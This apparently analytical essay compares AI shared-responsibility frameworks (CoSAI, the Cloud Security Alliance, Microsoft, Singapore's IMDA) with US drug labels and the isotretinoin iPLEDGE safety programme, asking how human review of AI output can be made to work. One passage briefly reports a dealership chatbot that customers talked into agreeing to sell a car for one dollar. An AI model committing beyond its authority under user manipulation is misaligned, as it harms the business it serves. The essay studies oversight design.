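Unlike CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance includes human supervision as a control. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives all five parties the same six instructions, which include setting checkpoints for high-impact decisions, recording overrides, and continuously assessing whether the supervision works. The continuous assessment goes beyond anything CoSAI asks for. However, when five parties all have the same duty, each can assume that another is doing it, which is the problem CoSAI's rule is meant to prevent.

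The extra instructions for model providers mostly concern their own staff, who should review training data and approve model updates that affect high-risk decisions such as hiring. One instruction also affects the deployer's reviewers, because it says model providers should supply explainability tools that help people understand the model's decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Under a separate control, model providers disclose risks such as "edge-case failure modes", and all parties must make their disclosures understandable and suited to the people who need them. A model provider that took both controls seriously would give a recruitment vendor much of what it needs to build a better review queue, but neither control requires the vendor to build one.

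The matrix is more specific about background checks on an organisation's new employees. If AI tools carry out the checks, a qualified reviewer must validate the results before the person starts work or the organisation makes any adverse employment decision. This specifies who must review and when, but the reviewer still has to find out elsewhere how the tool tends to fail.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance added a separate model for agents, the *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). It introduces an "agent owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, and sets out chains of accountability for agents that pass work to other agents. The Alliance's model gives anyone harmed a single party to approach, whereas CoSAI would split accountability for a highly autonomous agent's behaviour between two suppliers.

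In the recruitment example, the agent owner would probably be the employer. That role gives the employer a strong reason to demand information from its suppliers, but no new way to get it. An employer too small to negotiate with its vendor, let alone with the model provider, would be accountable without having much of that information.

### Microsoft and Singapore

Microsoft divides AI into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application, and usage. Even customers who buy a finished product keep duties in the usage layer, where Microsoft lists user training, access and data governance. Microsoft advises customers to teach their staff how AI differs from ordinary software, but its description of the three layers does not include reviewing the model's output as a task.

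Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products such as its Copilot, because these require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. This is probably good security advice, even though Microsoft profits from it. It reduces the deployer's oversight work less than its security work, because someone at the deployer still has to judge whether an answer is right.

Singapore's guidance for agents covers human review in much more detail. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and it addresses most of its advice on oversight to them. They should:

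- require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions;
- keep approval requests short, and make the risk clear;
- choose reviewers with enough expertise to judge the agent's work, and train them to spot its common failure modes;
- track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they decide.

If a supplier will not provide adequate security and control features, IMDA suggests that the deployer find an alternative or limit its use of the agent.

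IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything without thought. It can also mean that the agent is usually right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 1% of them wrong, and reviewers catch every error. They will override it 10 times. If another agent also makes 1,000 recommendations but gets 10% wrong, and its reviewers catch one error in ten, they will also override it 10 times but let 90 errors through. To tell the two groups of reviewers apart, the deployer has to know the right answer in at least some cases, for example by planting test cases in the queue.

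One of IMDA's case studies closely resembles the recruitment example. X0PA, a company that sells AI agents for recruitment, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, and shows recruiters a score and the reasons for each ranking. X0PA teaches users in training that the agents may misread unusual career paths and are less reliable for candidates with little structured data. As the application builder, it has taken on the job that CoSAI leaves unassigned, but mainly through training, so recruiters have to remember the warning when an unusual CV appears. The case study gives no figures for how often recruiters override the agents or how often they are right to do so.

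### Has anyone used the tables?

There is some evidence that companies use these tables, but none that the tables have improved human review. IMDA's case studies on accountability and oversight describe companies' practices but don't compare how well people reviewed the output before and after adopting them. PwC Singapore, for example, has divided the duties for its report-drafting agents among four groups. One person is accountable for each use of the system, and staff with subject expertise check its drafts. But PwC both built the system and uses it, so it did not have to agree the division with a supplier.

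CoSAI lists benefits such as faster vendor responses and shorter sales cycles, but offers no data on them. The framework dates only from May 2026, so the lack of results is unsurprising. Cloud customers were slow to adopt IMDSv2 even though a published table clearly listed this as their task, which is a reason not to expect much from assigning responsibility alone.

Within weeks of the approval of CoSAI's framework, *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) set out who would be responsible for what when a company uses Anthropic's Claude models. Chuvala is a consultant who sells this kind of work, and neither Anthropic nor CoSAI endorsed the mapping. It describes CoSAI's five intervention tiers almost in reverse. Its first tier is compulsory approval before an action and its fifth is an audit afterwards, so human control weakens as the numbers rise.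 In CoSAI's table, the fifth tier is an emergency shutdown. If a sympathetic specialist can read the table this way, a vendor and an employer may well agree on a "T4" control but mean different things by it.

### Do the tables help vendors avoid blame?

Chuvala's mapping also illustrates the main objection to such tables, which is that a supplier that wants to avoid blame can quote the rows that help it. AWS responded to the Capital One breach in much this way, by pointing to the customer's firewall. Chuvala tells companies to rewrite any policy that makes the AI provider responsible for accuracy, on the grounds that accuracy is a matter for the customer's risk decisions and application design. CoSAI's own text is less favourable to model providers, who must validate their models' performance and answer for model safety. The contributors that CoSAI names are all technology suppliers. This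 doesn't make the table unfair, but it is a reason for hospitals, banks and employers to check their own column carefully.

A table of tasks can also miss harms that no single task explains. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer, while AI agents spread authority along a chain of companies. It therefore calls for shared accountability for the chain's decisions and outcomes. In recruitment, for example, each company might complete every task in its column, and the software might still reject good applicants because of how its components work together.

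Defenders of the tables reply that leaving tasks unassigned is worse. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that early cloud customers did not know whether they or the provider would be liable for a breach, and that the shared responsibility model grew out of this confusion. CoSAI gives the example of a car dealership where customers talked the chatbot into agreeing to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. CoSAI says nobody had the job of deciding what the chatbot could commit to.

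The defenders are probably right that some table is better than none. A written division of responsibilities also gives a deployer a basis for making demands of its suppliers. CoSAI's minimum evidence from a model provider includes bias evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, and an employer or its vendor could ask for both before signing a contract. If the model provider refuses, or supplies evidence that turns out to be wrong, CoSAI leaves penalties, liability and remedies to the law and to whatever contracts the parties can negotiate.

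## Drug labels: warnings written by the maker, checks left to the doctor

Responsibility tables for AI are too new for anyone to know whether they change what people do. Drug safety in the United States has relied on a similar division of work for decades, and researchers have used prescription and insurance records to study what doctors did after particular warnings.

### Who writes the label and who acts on it

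A drug company tests its product and drafts the label, a document for health professionals that sets out the approved uses, doses and risks. The label also lists contraindications, the illnesses or other medicines that make the drug too dangerous for a patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence and approves the wording. The doctor then decides who gets the drug, looks for contraindications and orders any tests. The company is roughly like a model provider, and the doctor, or the hospital that employs the doctor, is like a deployer.

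Companies discover some harms only after a drug goes on sale. Wolfe points out in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* that studies before approval last a limited time and cover selected groups of patients. When a serious new risk appears, the FDA can call for a boxed warning, its strongest kind, which appears inside a black border on the label. The company may also send a "Dear Health Care Professional" (or "Dear Doctor") letter telling prescribers about the risk and how to reduce it.

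Under the learned intermediary doctrine, US courts generally hold that a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by giving their doctor an adequate warning. They reason that the doctor knows the patient and can understand a technical warning, whereas the company never meets the patient. One exception came in 1999, when New Jersey's highest court refused to give companies the doctrine's full protection for drugs they advertise directly to the public.

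The doctrine protects a company only if its warning is adequate, and FDA approval does not prove that it is. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a physician assistant in Vermont had injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a method called IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene but did not tell clinicians to use an intravenous drip, which is safer. Wyeth argued that state law could not make it liable for a label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court ruled against Wyeth, holding that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. It noted that FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. The jury had rejected Wyeth's argument that the assistant's errors, including exceeding the recommended dose, relieved the company of liability.

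Makers of generic copies largely escape this duty because federal law requires them to use the original maker's label. The law gives the original maker a strong reason to disclose risks and keep the disclosure up to date, but much less reason to find out whether doctors act on it.

### Cisapride

Janssen sold cisapride, under the name Propulsid, for night-time heartburn. Soon after it reached the US market in 1993, it became clear that the drug could cause life-threatening heart rhythm disturbances in some patients, including people with certain diseases and people taking certain other medicines. One of these medicines was the antibiotic erythromycin, which interferes with how the body breaks down cisapride. This account comes from *Inappropriate prescribing of a popular heartburn drug continues despite FDA regulatory action*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on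 health care quality. Janssen added a boxed warning in 1995. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the warning by adding more contraindications, and Janssen sent doctors a letter about them.

*Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, 2000) compared the year before the 1998 action with the year after it. The data came from two managed care organisations and one state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. They covered 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second, with some patients in both groups. Smalley's team searched the patients' computerised medical records for any contraindication listed on the label.

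| Site | Users with a contraindication, July 1997 to June 1998 | July 1998 to June 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

Smalley concluded that the FDA's action had "no material effect" on contraindicated use. Such use fell only slightly even among patients who started cisapride after the warning. The advice should have been easiest to follow for these patients, since their doctors had no established treatment to disrupt.

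The study may somewhat understate the effect of warnings. Doctors had already had one boxed warning for three years, so the comparison measures only what a stronger one added. The percentages also cover only people who took the drug, so they would not show whether some doctors responded by prescribing less cisapride to everybody. The number of users did fall by about 10%. But even if the warning caused the whole decline, more than half of the remaining Medicaid users had a condition or another prescription that should have ruled the drug out.

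Doctors did better at avoiding dangerous combinations of medicines, but it took years. UChicago Medicine's *Study* (2012), a summary of a systematic review of research on FDA warnings, reports that the use of cisapride with contraindicated drugs changed greatly only after the June 1998 alert, the third since February 1995. Smalley's figures also counted diseases, which are probably harder to catch because a pharmacist can see a second prescription but often cannot see a diagnosis.

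By the end of 1999, doctors and others had reported 341 cases of heart rhythm abnormalities in cisapride users, including 80 deaths (Pharmaceutical Online, *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride*, 2000). About 85% of the cases were in patients with known risk factors, according to the drug reference Skyscape. Janssen and the FDA had therefore identified most of the people at risk, though perhaps some only after they fell ill. Even perfect compliance with the label's warnings would not have prevented the other 15%, or about 50 cases.

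In early 2000 the FDA tried again, telling doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and to check the patient's heart with an electrocardiogram first (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). In March, Janssen announced that it would stop marketing the drug in the United States that July, after which patients could get it only through a limited-access programme. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, somebody had to certify that the patient had had an electrocardiogram, had tried alternatives and was taking none of 41 contraindicated drugs. Doctors were already supposed to make most of these checks under the earlier warnings.

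### Warnings that changed prescribing

Other warnings have had clear effects. In March 2020 the FDA announced a boxed warning for montelukast, an asthma drug, about possible psychiatric effects such as depression and suicidal thoughts. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, analysed insurance claims from October 2017 to December 2022, with roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients in each month they list. They used interrupted time series analysis, estimating the trend before the warning and measuring departures from it, so that a decline already under way would not be mistaken for an effect of the warning.

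Before the announcement, about 5.8 of every 1,000 patients who were not on montelukast started it each month. Afterwards the rate dropped by 1.7, or nearly 30%, and stayed lower. Total use fell by only about 5%, from 160 to 152 per 1,000 patients, because most people already taking the drug continued. The pandemic began in the same month but probably does not explain the drop, because use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising. Similarly, AWS's changed defaults applied only to new machines. This suggests that a warning about an AI product is most useful before a deployer has built its routine around the product.

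The montelukast figures show that doctors responded, but a count of prescriptions doesn't measure how carefully they weighed each asthma case, as the FDA had advised. Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that montelukast causes psychiatric harm is mixed, so some patients may have missed a useful treatment.

In 2008, a letter to doctors in Germany described newly found side effects of the antibiotic moxifloxacin, including severe liver damage. *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour* (Georgi, Tesch and colleagues, 2020) examined 184,134 antibiotic prescriptions in the state of Saxony. Moxifloxacin's share of pneumonia prescriptions fell from 29% in the two years before the letter to 13% in 2009 and 2010, while the share for levofloxacin, a closely related antibiotic, rose from 11% to 16%. In 2012 another letter restricted levofloxacin too,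 and its share then fell. A 2009 letter narrowing moxifloxacin's approved uses had no detectable effect.

Doctors can also react too broadly to a warning. The FDA warned about suicidal thoughts in young people on antidepressants so that doctors would monitor young patients more closely. UChicago Medicine reports that the warnings also reduced antidepressant use among adults. Howell's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* describes a 2024 review which found that the warnings may instead have reduced mental health care and increased suicide deaths. An employer that hears about a bias in its screening software could similarly overreact by replacing the software with a less reliable manual process instead of reviewing the affected applications.

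### Avoiding a drug and monitoring a patient

The type of advice seems to matter a good deal. *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011), the review that UChicago Medicine summarises, covered 49 studies of 16 drugs or drug classes and grouped the results by what the FDA had recommended.

| The FDA's advice | What doctors generally did |
|---|---|
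| Be cautious about a serious side effect | Responses varied widely; use fell faster where alternatives existed |
| Avoid the drug in one group of patients | Prescribed less to that group, and often to others too |
| Avoid combining it with another drug | Cut back gradually, usually after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Test or monitor patients more closely | Changed little, or only for a short time |

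AHRQ's *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* reports, for example, that advising doctors to monitor patients on antipsychotic drugs for diabetes and high blood fats had minimal or temporary effects.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, could damage the liver, and blood tests could detect the damage early. Between 1997 and 1999, the recommended number of tests in the first year of treatment rose from none to six, then eight, then twelve, and doctors received letters about the changes. *More Evidence that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Regulatory Actions Fail* (2001), from Public Citizen's newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that a study in the medical journal *JAMA* found the share of patients who had some liver testing before starting the drug rose from 15% to 44.6%. In the last period studied, 33.4% had a follow-up test after one month,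 but only 13% did after five months of continuous use. Fewer than 5% had every recommended test.

Medicaid patients in Ohio had even less testing. Cluxton, Li and colleagues (2005) found in *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring* that the share of patients tested before treatment rose from under 9% to a peak of about 26%, then dropped to 18% in 1999, around the time of the fourth letter and the launch of a competing drug. Troglitazone left the US market in March 2000, after 90 reported cases of liver failure.

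A repeated task has many chances to fail. If each of twelve tests had an independent 80% chance of being done, only about 7% of patients would get all twelve (0.8 to the twelfth power). Avoiding a drug, by contrast, often takes a doctor only one decision per patient. Human review of AI output is much more like the liver tests, because the reviewer has to do it properly for every case, and most cases will turn out to be fine.

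Incomplete monitoring may still have done some good. *Troglitazone (Rezulin) and hepatic injury* (2001) reports that severe liver disease among users, measured by hospital cases with jaundice, fell from 16.0 per 100,000 person-years in the drug's first year to 6.1 and then 3.6. The fall could also reflect better selection of patients, since the danger was widely publicised, or a decline in reporting. *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now* reports that the FDA believed doctors were under-reporting liver failure and called their compliance with initial tests "poor". These uncertainties make it hard to say how many patients the tests saved.

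### Why doctors missed or ignored the warnings

Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings, in 250 classes. Many boxes cover more than one kind of harm, and no official source compiles them by drug or class. A doctor prescribes only some of these drugs, but also has to keep up with every warning that isn't boxed. A common theme in Dusetzina's review is that doctors and patients were largely unaware of specific recommendations. Fear of lawsuits could make this worse, because a company that may have to defend its label in court has good reason to add a warning, even if it makes the important ones harder to find.

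Precise instructions work better. In 2011 doctors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland received letters about citalopram, an antidepressant that can disturb heart rhythm. The letters set new maximum doses and advised against combining citalopram with other drugs that carry the same risk. *Dear Doctor Letters regarding citalopram and escitalopram* (de Bardeci, Greil and colleagues, 2022) studied hospital patients with depression in the six years before and the six years after the letters. The share of citalopram patients on doses above the new limit fell from 16% to 5%, but the share taking citalopram with another potentially risky psychiatric drug hardly changed, from 31.5% to 30%.

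A doctor can check a dose against a number while writing the prescription. Avoiding a risky combination is harder, because the doctor has to know which other drugs are risky and may have to give up a treatment that works. Some doctors who kept prescribing combinations probably did so deliberately, since the German psychiatric association had publicly argued that the warnings went too far. Low compliance can therefore reflect professional judgment as well as inattention, and prescription records alone aren't enough to tell which. An employer that ignores a model provider's advice may likewise be acting on judgment or not paying attention.

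Advice about particular patients is especially hard to convey. After warnings that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might cause bladder cancer, its total use fell substantially in Australia and the United Kingdom. But *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories*, by Mintzes, Roughead and colleagues, found that the details about which patients were most at risk did not influence who received it over the next 11 months. German doctors likewise did not selectively avoid the two antibiotics in patients with irregular heartbeats after letters added this side effect to the warnings. Similarly, if a model provider warns of errors on one type of CV, employers might conclude only that the software is unreliable.

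Most of these warnings also reached doctors at the wrong time, because a letter might arrive a year before the relevant patient. To address this, one hospital-based team built its own alert system, described in *Impact of a web-based clinical information system on cisapride drug interactions* (McMullin, Reichley and colleagues, 1999). The software combined each patient's pharmacy records, laboratory results and personal details to detect dangerous combinations. It issued a second alert when staff had overridden the first one during order processing. In 1994 and 1995, before the system started, 9.0% of cisapride orders involved a dangerous combination, compared with 3.1% over the next two years. Patients' average time on such a combination fell from 4.1 days to 1.6.

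This was a simple before-and-after comparison, and Janssen issued its first boxed warning partway through. But according to the systematic review, the large changes in co-prescribing came after June 1998, when this study had already ended, so the alerts probably account for most of the improvement. Their effect was also much larger than the two-point change that Smalley measured, although the two studies counted different things, since the hospital's system checked for dangerous drug combinations but not for contraindicated diseases.

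Dutch pharmacies also had checking software, but their results were less encouraging. *Use of Cisapride with Contraindicated Drugs in the Netherlands* (De Bruin, Panneman and colleagues, 2002), a study that Janssen helped fund, compared cisapride users with the general population. In 1994, cisapride users took interacting drugs on 85% as many days as the general popularity of those drugs would predict. By 1998, that had fallen to about half. Yet the days on which they took a risky combination rose from 40 to 63 per 10,000 days of cisapride use, mainly because doctors were prescribing far more of one antibiotic, clarithromycin. Similarly, a deployer's reviewers could catch a growing share of errors while more errors get through, if the total number of errors rises fast enough.

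Finally, *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* notes that researchers have evaluated relatively few regulatory warnings, often with weak methods that may overstate the warnings' effects. Caleb Alexander, who directed the systematic review, suggested that the government monitor what doctors prescribe and target its warnings accordingly. He told American Medical News (2012) that the FDA "might learn a thing or two" from drug companies and should identify high-volume prescribers and send messages directly to them. Companies already use such methods to sell drugs. Much of the data needed to follow up a warning therefore exists, but the companies' duty to warn does not require them to use it for that purpose.

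### How far the comparison applies to AI

A model card is much like a drug label. In both cases, the organisation that knows the product writes a document, and a busy professional elsewhere has to remember it when a relevant case comes up. Most of the differences between the two are reasons to expect written warnings to work less well for AI.

A drug remains the same compound for as long as it is sold. The cisapride that Janssen sold in 1999 was the same as in 1993, so doctors had six years to learn one set of dangers. But a model provider may replace its model within months, and an application builder can change a product's behaviour in an afternoon by rewriting the prompt, so advice about failure modes goes out of date just as quickly.

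Drug companies also have to run trials in patients before they can sell a new drug. These trials miss some harms, but they test the drug on people with the illness it is meant to treat. Employers often get a general-purpose language model that has had no comparable trial on the job they have in mind. The provider may know that the model makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often it will make it in a particular employer's applications.

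The learned intermediary doctrine depends on the prescriber's expertise. Prescribers have years of training in the subject of the warnings, usually examine the patient themselves, and can lose their licences. The doctrine's logic might extend to a radiologist who uses AI to read scans, but it is a poor fit for a recruiter who has had an hour's training on the software and has 14 seconds for each application. Licensed doctors left 58% of one group of cisapride users on a drug the label said they should not take, so a model provider has little reason to expect recruiters to follow warnings in a PDF more reliably.

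In other respects AI suppliers have an easier task. Janssen could not alter the tablets in a patient's cupboard or make them display a warning. A recruitment vendor can change the review queue for all its customers with one update, and can check its logs to see whether recruiters opened the flagged cases. But McMullin's alerts depended on the hospital's laboratory results and pharmacy records. A vendor building something similar would need the model provider to describe the failure and the employer to share enough data for the software to detect it.

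## Drug safety programmes: checks the maker must build

Since 2007, US law has let the FDA require a drug company to design and run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). According to the FDA's *Roles of Different Participants in REMS*, the agency requires one when the label alone cannot ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

Some of these programmes consist only of letters, websites and fact sheets. Stricter ones contain "elements to assure safe use". The FDA's examples include certifying doctors and pharmacies, and documenting a monthly laboratory test before the pharmacist hands over the drug. In late 2014, 39 of about 75 programmes had such elements, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a guide for physicians.

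A compulsory laboratory test is a check that the drug's maker, which knows the dangers, must build into the daily work of doctors and pharmacists it does not employ. The largest programme covers the acne drug isotretinoin and followed three weaker attempts to control the same risk.

### From a sticker to a locked prescription

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane, treats severe acne. It can cause life-threatening birth defects if a patient takes it during pregnancy, even briefly. The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for its outside advisers, describes how the safeguards developed.

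When the FDA approved the drug in 1982, the maker relied on labels and letters to warn doctors. In 1988 it added an education programme with consent forms and reminders. Data presented in 2000 showed that 36% of women of childbearing age had still started treatment without a pregnancy test.

The maker then asked doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show the pharmacist that they had done the counselling and testing. Pharmacists could not see the test results. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried a sticker, but about 9% of the women whose prescriptions had one said they had not been tested.

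iPLEDGE fully replaced the stickers in March 2006. The companies that make isotretinoin built it in collaboration with the FDA. Under iPLEDGE, a pharmacist may dispense the drug only after a central computer system issues an authorisation number, and the system issues one only when it holds all the required records.

### How a patient gets the drug

For a patient who could become pregnant, the process worked like this under the rules in force in early 2023:

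1. The doctor reads the makers' guide, enrols in the programme and renews the certification every year.
2. The doctor enrols the patient, explains the risks and orders a first pregnancy test.
3. The patient uses two forms of contraception, or commits to abstinence, for at least 30 days.
4. The patient takes a second test through a certified laboratory.
5. The doctor enters the result, confirms the counselling and records the patient's contraception. The patient answers comprehension questions and enters the contraception separately. If the two main methods do not match, the system refuses the prescription.
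6. The pharmacist, whose pharmacy must also be certified, requests the authorisation number.
7. The patient collects no more than 30 days' supply, within seven days of giving the sample for the test.

The testing, data entry and authorisation then repeat every month. Patients who cannot become pregnant must also enrol, partly because a pharmacist cannot tell from a name or appearance who is at risk.

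The makers' duties go well beyond writing instructions.

| Part of the programme | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, website, call centre, database | Makers, through a contractor | FDA, using the makers' regular assessments |
| Counselling, test orders, data entry | Doctors and their staff | Makers monitor them and can withdraw certification |
| Authorisation of each prescription | Pharmacists | Makers audit 10% of active pharmacies a year, up to 400 |
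| Supply to certified pharmacies only | Wholesalers | Makers audit all of them every year |

The makers must provide the system, so they presumably pay for it. Doctors and pharmacies supply their own staff time, and patients may have to pay for extra visits and tests. The audits in the table cover only 400 pharmacies, less than 1% of the more than 50,000 enrolled. The rules set no similar quota for auditing doctors, who enter the most important facts.

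### Compliance, with and without something to withhold

Pharmacists almost always obtained the number. Between March 2017 and December 2021, the makers confirmed 0.6 to 2 cases of dispensing without it per 10,000 authorised prescriptions. Doctors followed the written warnings about cisapride far less closely.

The low figure for isotretinoin shows only that the records were complete. They could still be false, because the system requires a test result but does not capture where or how the patient took the test. During the pandemic, the programme accepted home tests, and the FDA reports that 15.7% of 89 patients using them at one large institution falsified results. In published cases, patients sent in stock images from the internet or reused an old photograph.

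The programme also requires a pregnancy test at the end of treatment and another 30 days later, because the drug remains dangerous for a month. In 2021, 80.2% of patients who finished treatment did not complete these tests. Most knew about them, since 83.4% answered a question on the subject correctly. A patient who skips a test during treatment gets no more capsules, but after treatment the makers have nothing to withhold. Patients who have finished treatment also have less reason to see the doctor, but the contrast is still striking because the drug, the risk and the kind of test are the same.

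A recruitment vendor could probably get similar compliance by blocking every rejection until a recruiter had opened the CV and recorded a decision. Its log would then show nearly complete review, just as the yellow stickers showed nearly complete testing. A laboratory can confirm whether a patient is pregnant, but not whether a recruiter thought about a CV, so the vendor would still need test cases with known answers. It would also have trouble enforcing any check after the decision. Once the employer has filled the post, compliance with a required second look at rejected applicants might be no higher than it was for the tests after treatment.

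### How many pregnancies did it prevent?

IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing from the makers' joint group, reports that the programme detected at least 516 pregnancies before treatment in its first 16 years. These detections are the programme's clearest successes, because each patient had passed the first pregnancy test and would otherwise have been close to starting the drug.

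In recent years the programme has recorded fewer than one pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant and received at least one authorisation. IPMG cites this alongside an annual rate of 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women and girls aged 15 to 44, while acknowledging that a direct comparison is impossible. A course of isotretinoin usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks, and over that period the general rate would be about 13 to 17 per 1,000.

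The programme also counts only pregnancies that somebody reports or that appear in a test result. But under-reporting alone could explain the gap only if the programme missed more than nine in ten pregnancies. Some of the gap surely reflects who takes the drug, since patients who agree to monthly tests and two forms of contraception are not typical.

Canada's programme, another loose comparison, relies on education and written consent, and no system monitors compliance. Researchers there found 1,473 pregnancies among 59,271 female patients, or about 25 per 1,000, during treatment and in the period after it. They estimated that the Canadian approach was 50% to 70% effective. iPLEDGE very likely does better, though none of these figures separates the effect of withholding the drug from the effect of more counselling.

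The American programme still records more than 180 pregnancies in each reporting period. Between 62% and 72% of them began while the patient was taking the drug. A test before each prescription detects an existing pregnancy, but it cannot prevent one that begins a week later. The most common reasons patients and doctors gave were not using two methods of contraception, failed contraception and unsuccessful abstinence. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory meeting suggested that the programme might have "maximized our ability to control people".

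### What the delays cost

From March to December 2021, the system authorised 1.8 million prescriptions and logged 2.9 million reasons for refusing one. The system can refuse the same prescription several times before authorising it, so these figures do not mean that most patients went without their medicine. The refusals led to many phone calls between pharmacies, patients and doctors' offices.

About half of all patients cannot become pregnant, but their doctors still had to confirm every month that they had counselled them. In the year to February 2023, missing confirmations caused 72% to 78% of this group's refusals. The rules were even harsher at first. In 2006, a man who did not collect his capsules within seven days had to wait another 23 days. After complaints, the FDA told the makers to remove that wait.

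A similar wait remained for patients who could become pregnant. Anyone who missed the first seven-day window had to wait at least 19 days from the last test before taking another. From March 2017 to early 2023, this rule delayed 173,311 courses of treatment, and the programme detected 12 pregnancies during the wait. That is about 14,400 delays for each pregnancy found. An immediate second test might have caught some of the 12.

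Whether that is too many depends on how one weighs a few weeks of acne against a severe birth defect. But the software made patients wait whether they relied on condoms or had a contraceptive implant, which very rarely fails. A doctor would probably have treated the two groups differently.

### The 2021 changeover

In 2021 the contractor that ran iPLEDGE decided to stop running it, giving what IPMG calls "relatively short notice". The makers moved the programme to a new contractor and launched the new system on 13 December, after a weekend when pharmacies could not obtain any authorisations.

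The new system could not use the old encrypted passwords, and user data did not merge properly. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in without help from the call centre, which could not handle the volume of calls. Many patients had their treatment interrupted. The makers had less excuse because the original launch in 2006 had also overloaded the call centre.

They had made other changes at the same time, each of which added work during the weeks when logging in was hardest. Many pharmacists had obtained authorisations through a "switch" connected to pharmacy management software. The *iPLEDGE Transition FAQ* explains that the new system removed this option, so pharmacists had to use the programme's website or telephone line. Doctors also had to confirm a new risk category for every enrolled patient the first time they logged in.

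The FDA could not simply repair the system. Its update page, *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, records that a month after the launch the agency had proposed two temporary solutions, but the makers said they could not introduce either quickly. By then the makers reported that most users had access again, but the FDA said significant work remained.

A doctor who disagrees with a label, or loses it, can still prescribe the drug. But when a compulsory check runs on the maker's computers, every pharmacy in the country depends on those computers. An AI vendor that blocks decisions until its software has recorded a review would create the same dependence. The vendor would need a fallback that lets urgent work continue without becoming the usual way around the check.

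### Who wanted the stricter rules?

The makers supported keeping some checks they could have tried to drop. In their 2023 briefing they called the 19-day wait "essential" and wanted to keep testing in certified laboratories. They proposed that doctors confirm counselling every 120 days for patients who cannot become pregnant.

The FDA went further than they did. In November 2023, it told the makers to end the 19-day wait, drop the requirement for certified laboratories and, for patients who cannot become pregnant, require a record of counselling only at enrolment. It also let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, which its staff had opposed that spring. Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA To* credits the panel of outside advisers with changing the agency's position.

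The makers' caution is understandable, because people may blame them for a birth defect, whereas a delay mostly hurts patients and doctors. A model provider worried about lawsuits might likewise demand more human review than is useful, because deployers would pay for the reviewers. Users need some way to object. According to the American Academy of Dermatology (AAD), many of the advisers wanted the makers' group to include representatives of doctors and others affected by iPLEDGE, and to meet with them regularly.

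Changing the rules in software took much longer than deciding to change them. The FDA approved the makers' revised programme in February 2026 and expected it to start on 8 August. It then moved the start to 15 November, almost three years after the original order, to allow more testing (FDA, *Implementation for iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026). In the meantime, the FDA chose not to enforce some of the rules on where patients take tests, but the 19-day wait still applied.

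The revision also shifts some work to doctors and pharmacies. Doctors who accept home tests must devise their own procedures against falsified results. NCPA's *Changes coming to iPLEDGE REMS on Nov. 15* (2026), a notice from a pharmacists' association, lists new tasks for pharmacies. For patients who cannot become pregnant, for example, the pharmacist must now enter the doctor's identification number to confirm that the doctor is certified.

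### A consent rule that came late

Erythropoiesis-stimulating agents treat anaemia caused by chemotherapy, but they increase the risk of blood clots and death in cancer patients. They received a boxed warning in 2007. In 2010 the FDA added a REMS, which required cancer patients to give consent after learning about these risks.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents among Veterans Administration*, applied the same kind of trend analysis as the montelukast study to 91,233 courses of chemotherapy in the US health system for military veterans. Between 2005 and 2012, the share of patients with this anaemia who received one of the drugs, epoetin, fell from 22% to 1%, and the share who received the other, darbepoetin, fell from 11% to 1%.

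Use was already falling before the warning, and immediately after it dropped a further 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. The REMS brought no such drop, probably because there was little use left to reduce, but it may have affected which patients got the drugs. The average haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) at the start of treatment fell from 30% to 21%, so doctors were reserving the drugs for more severe anaemia.

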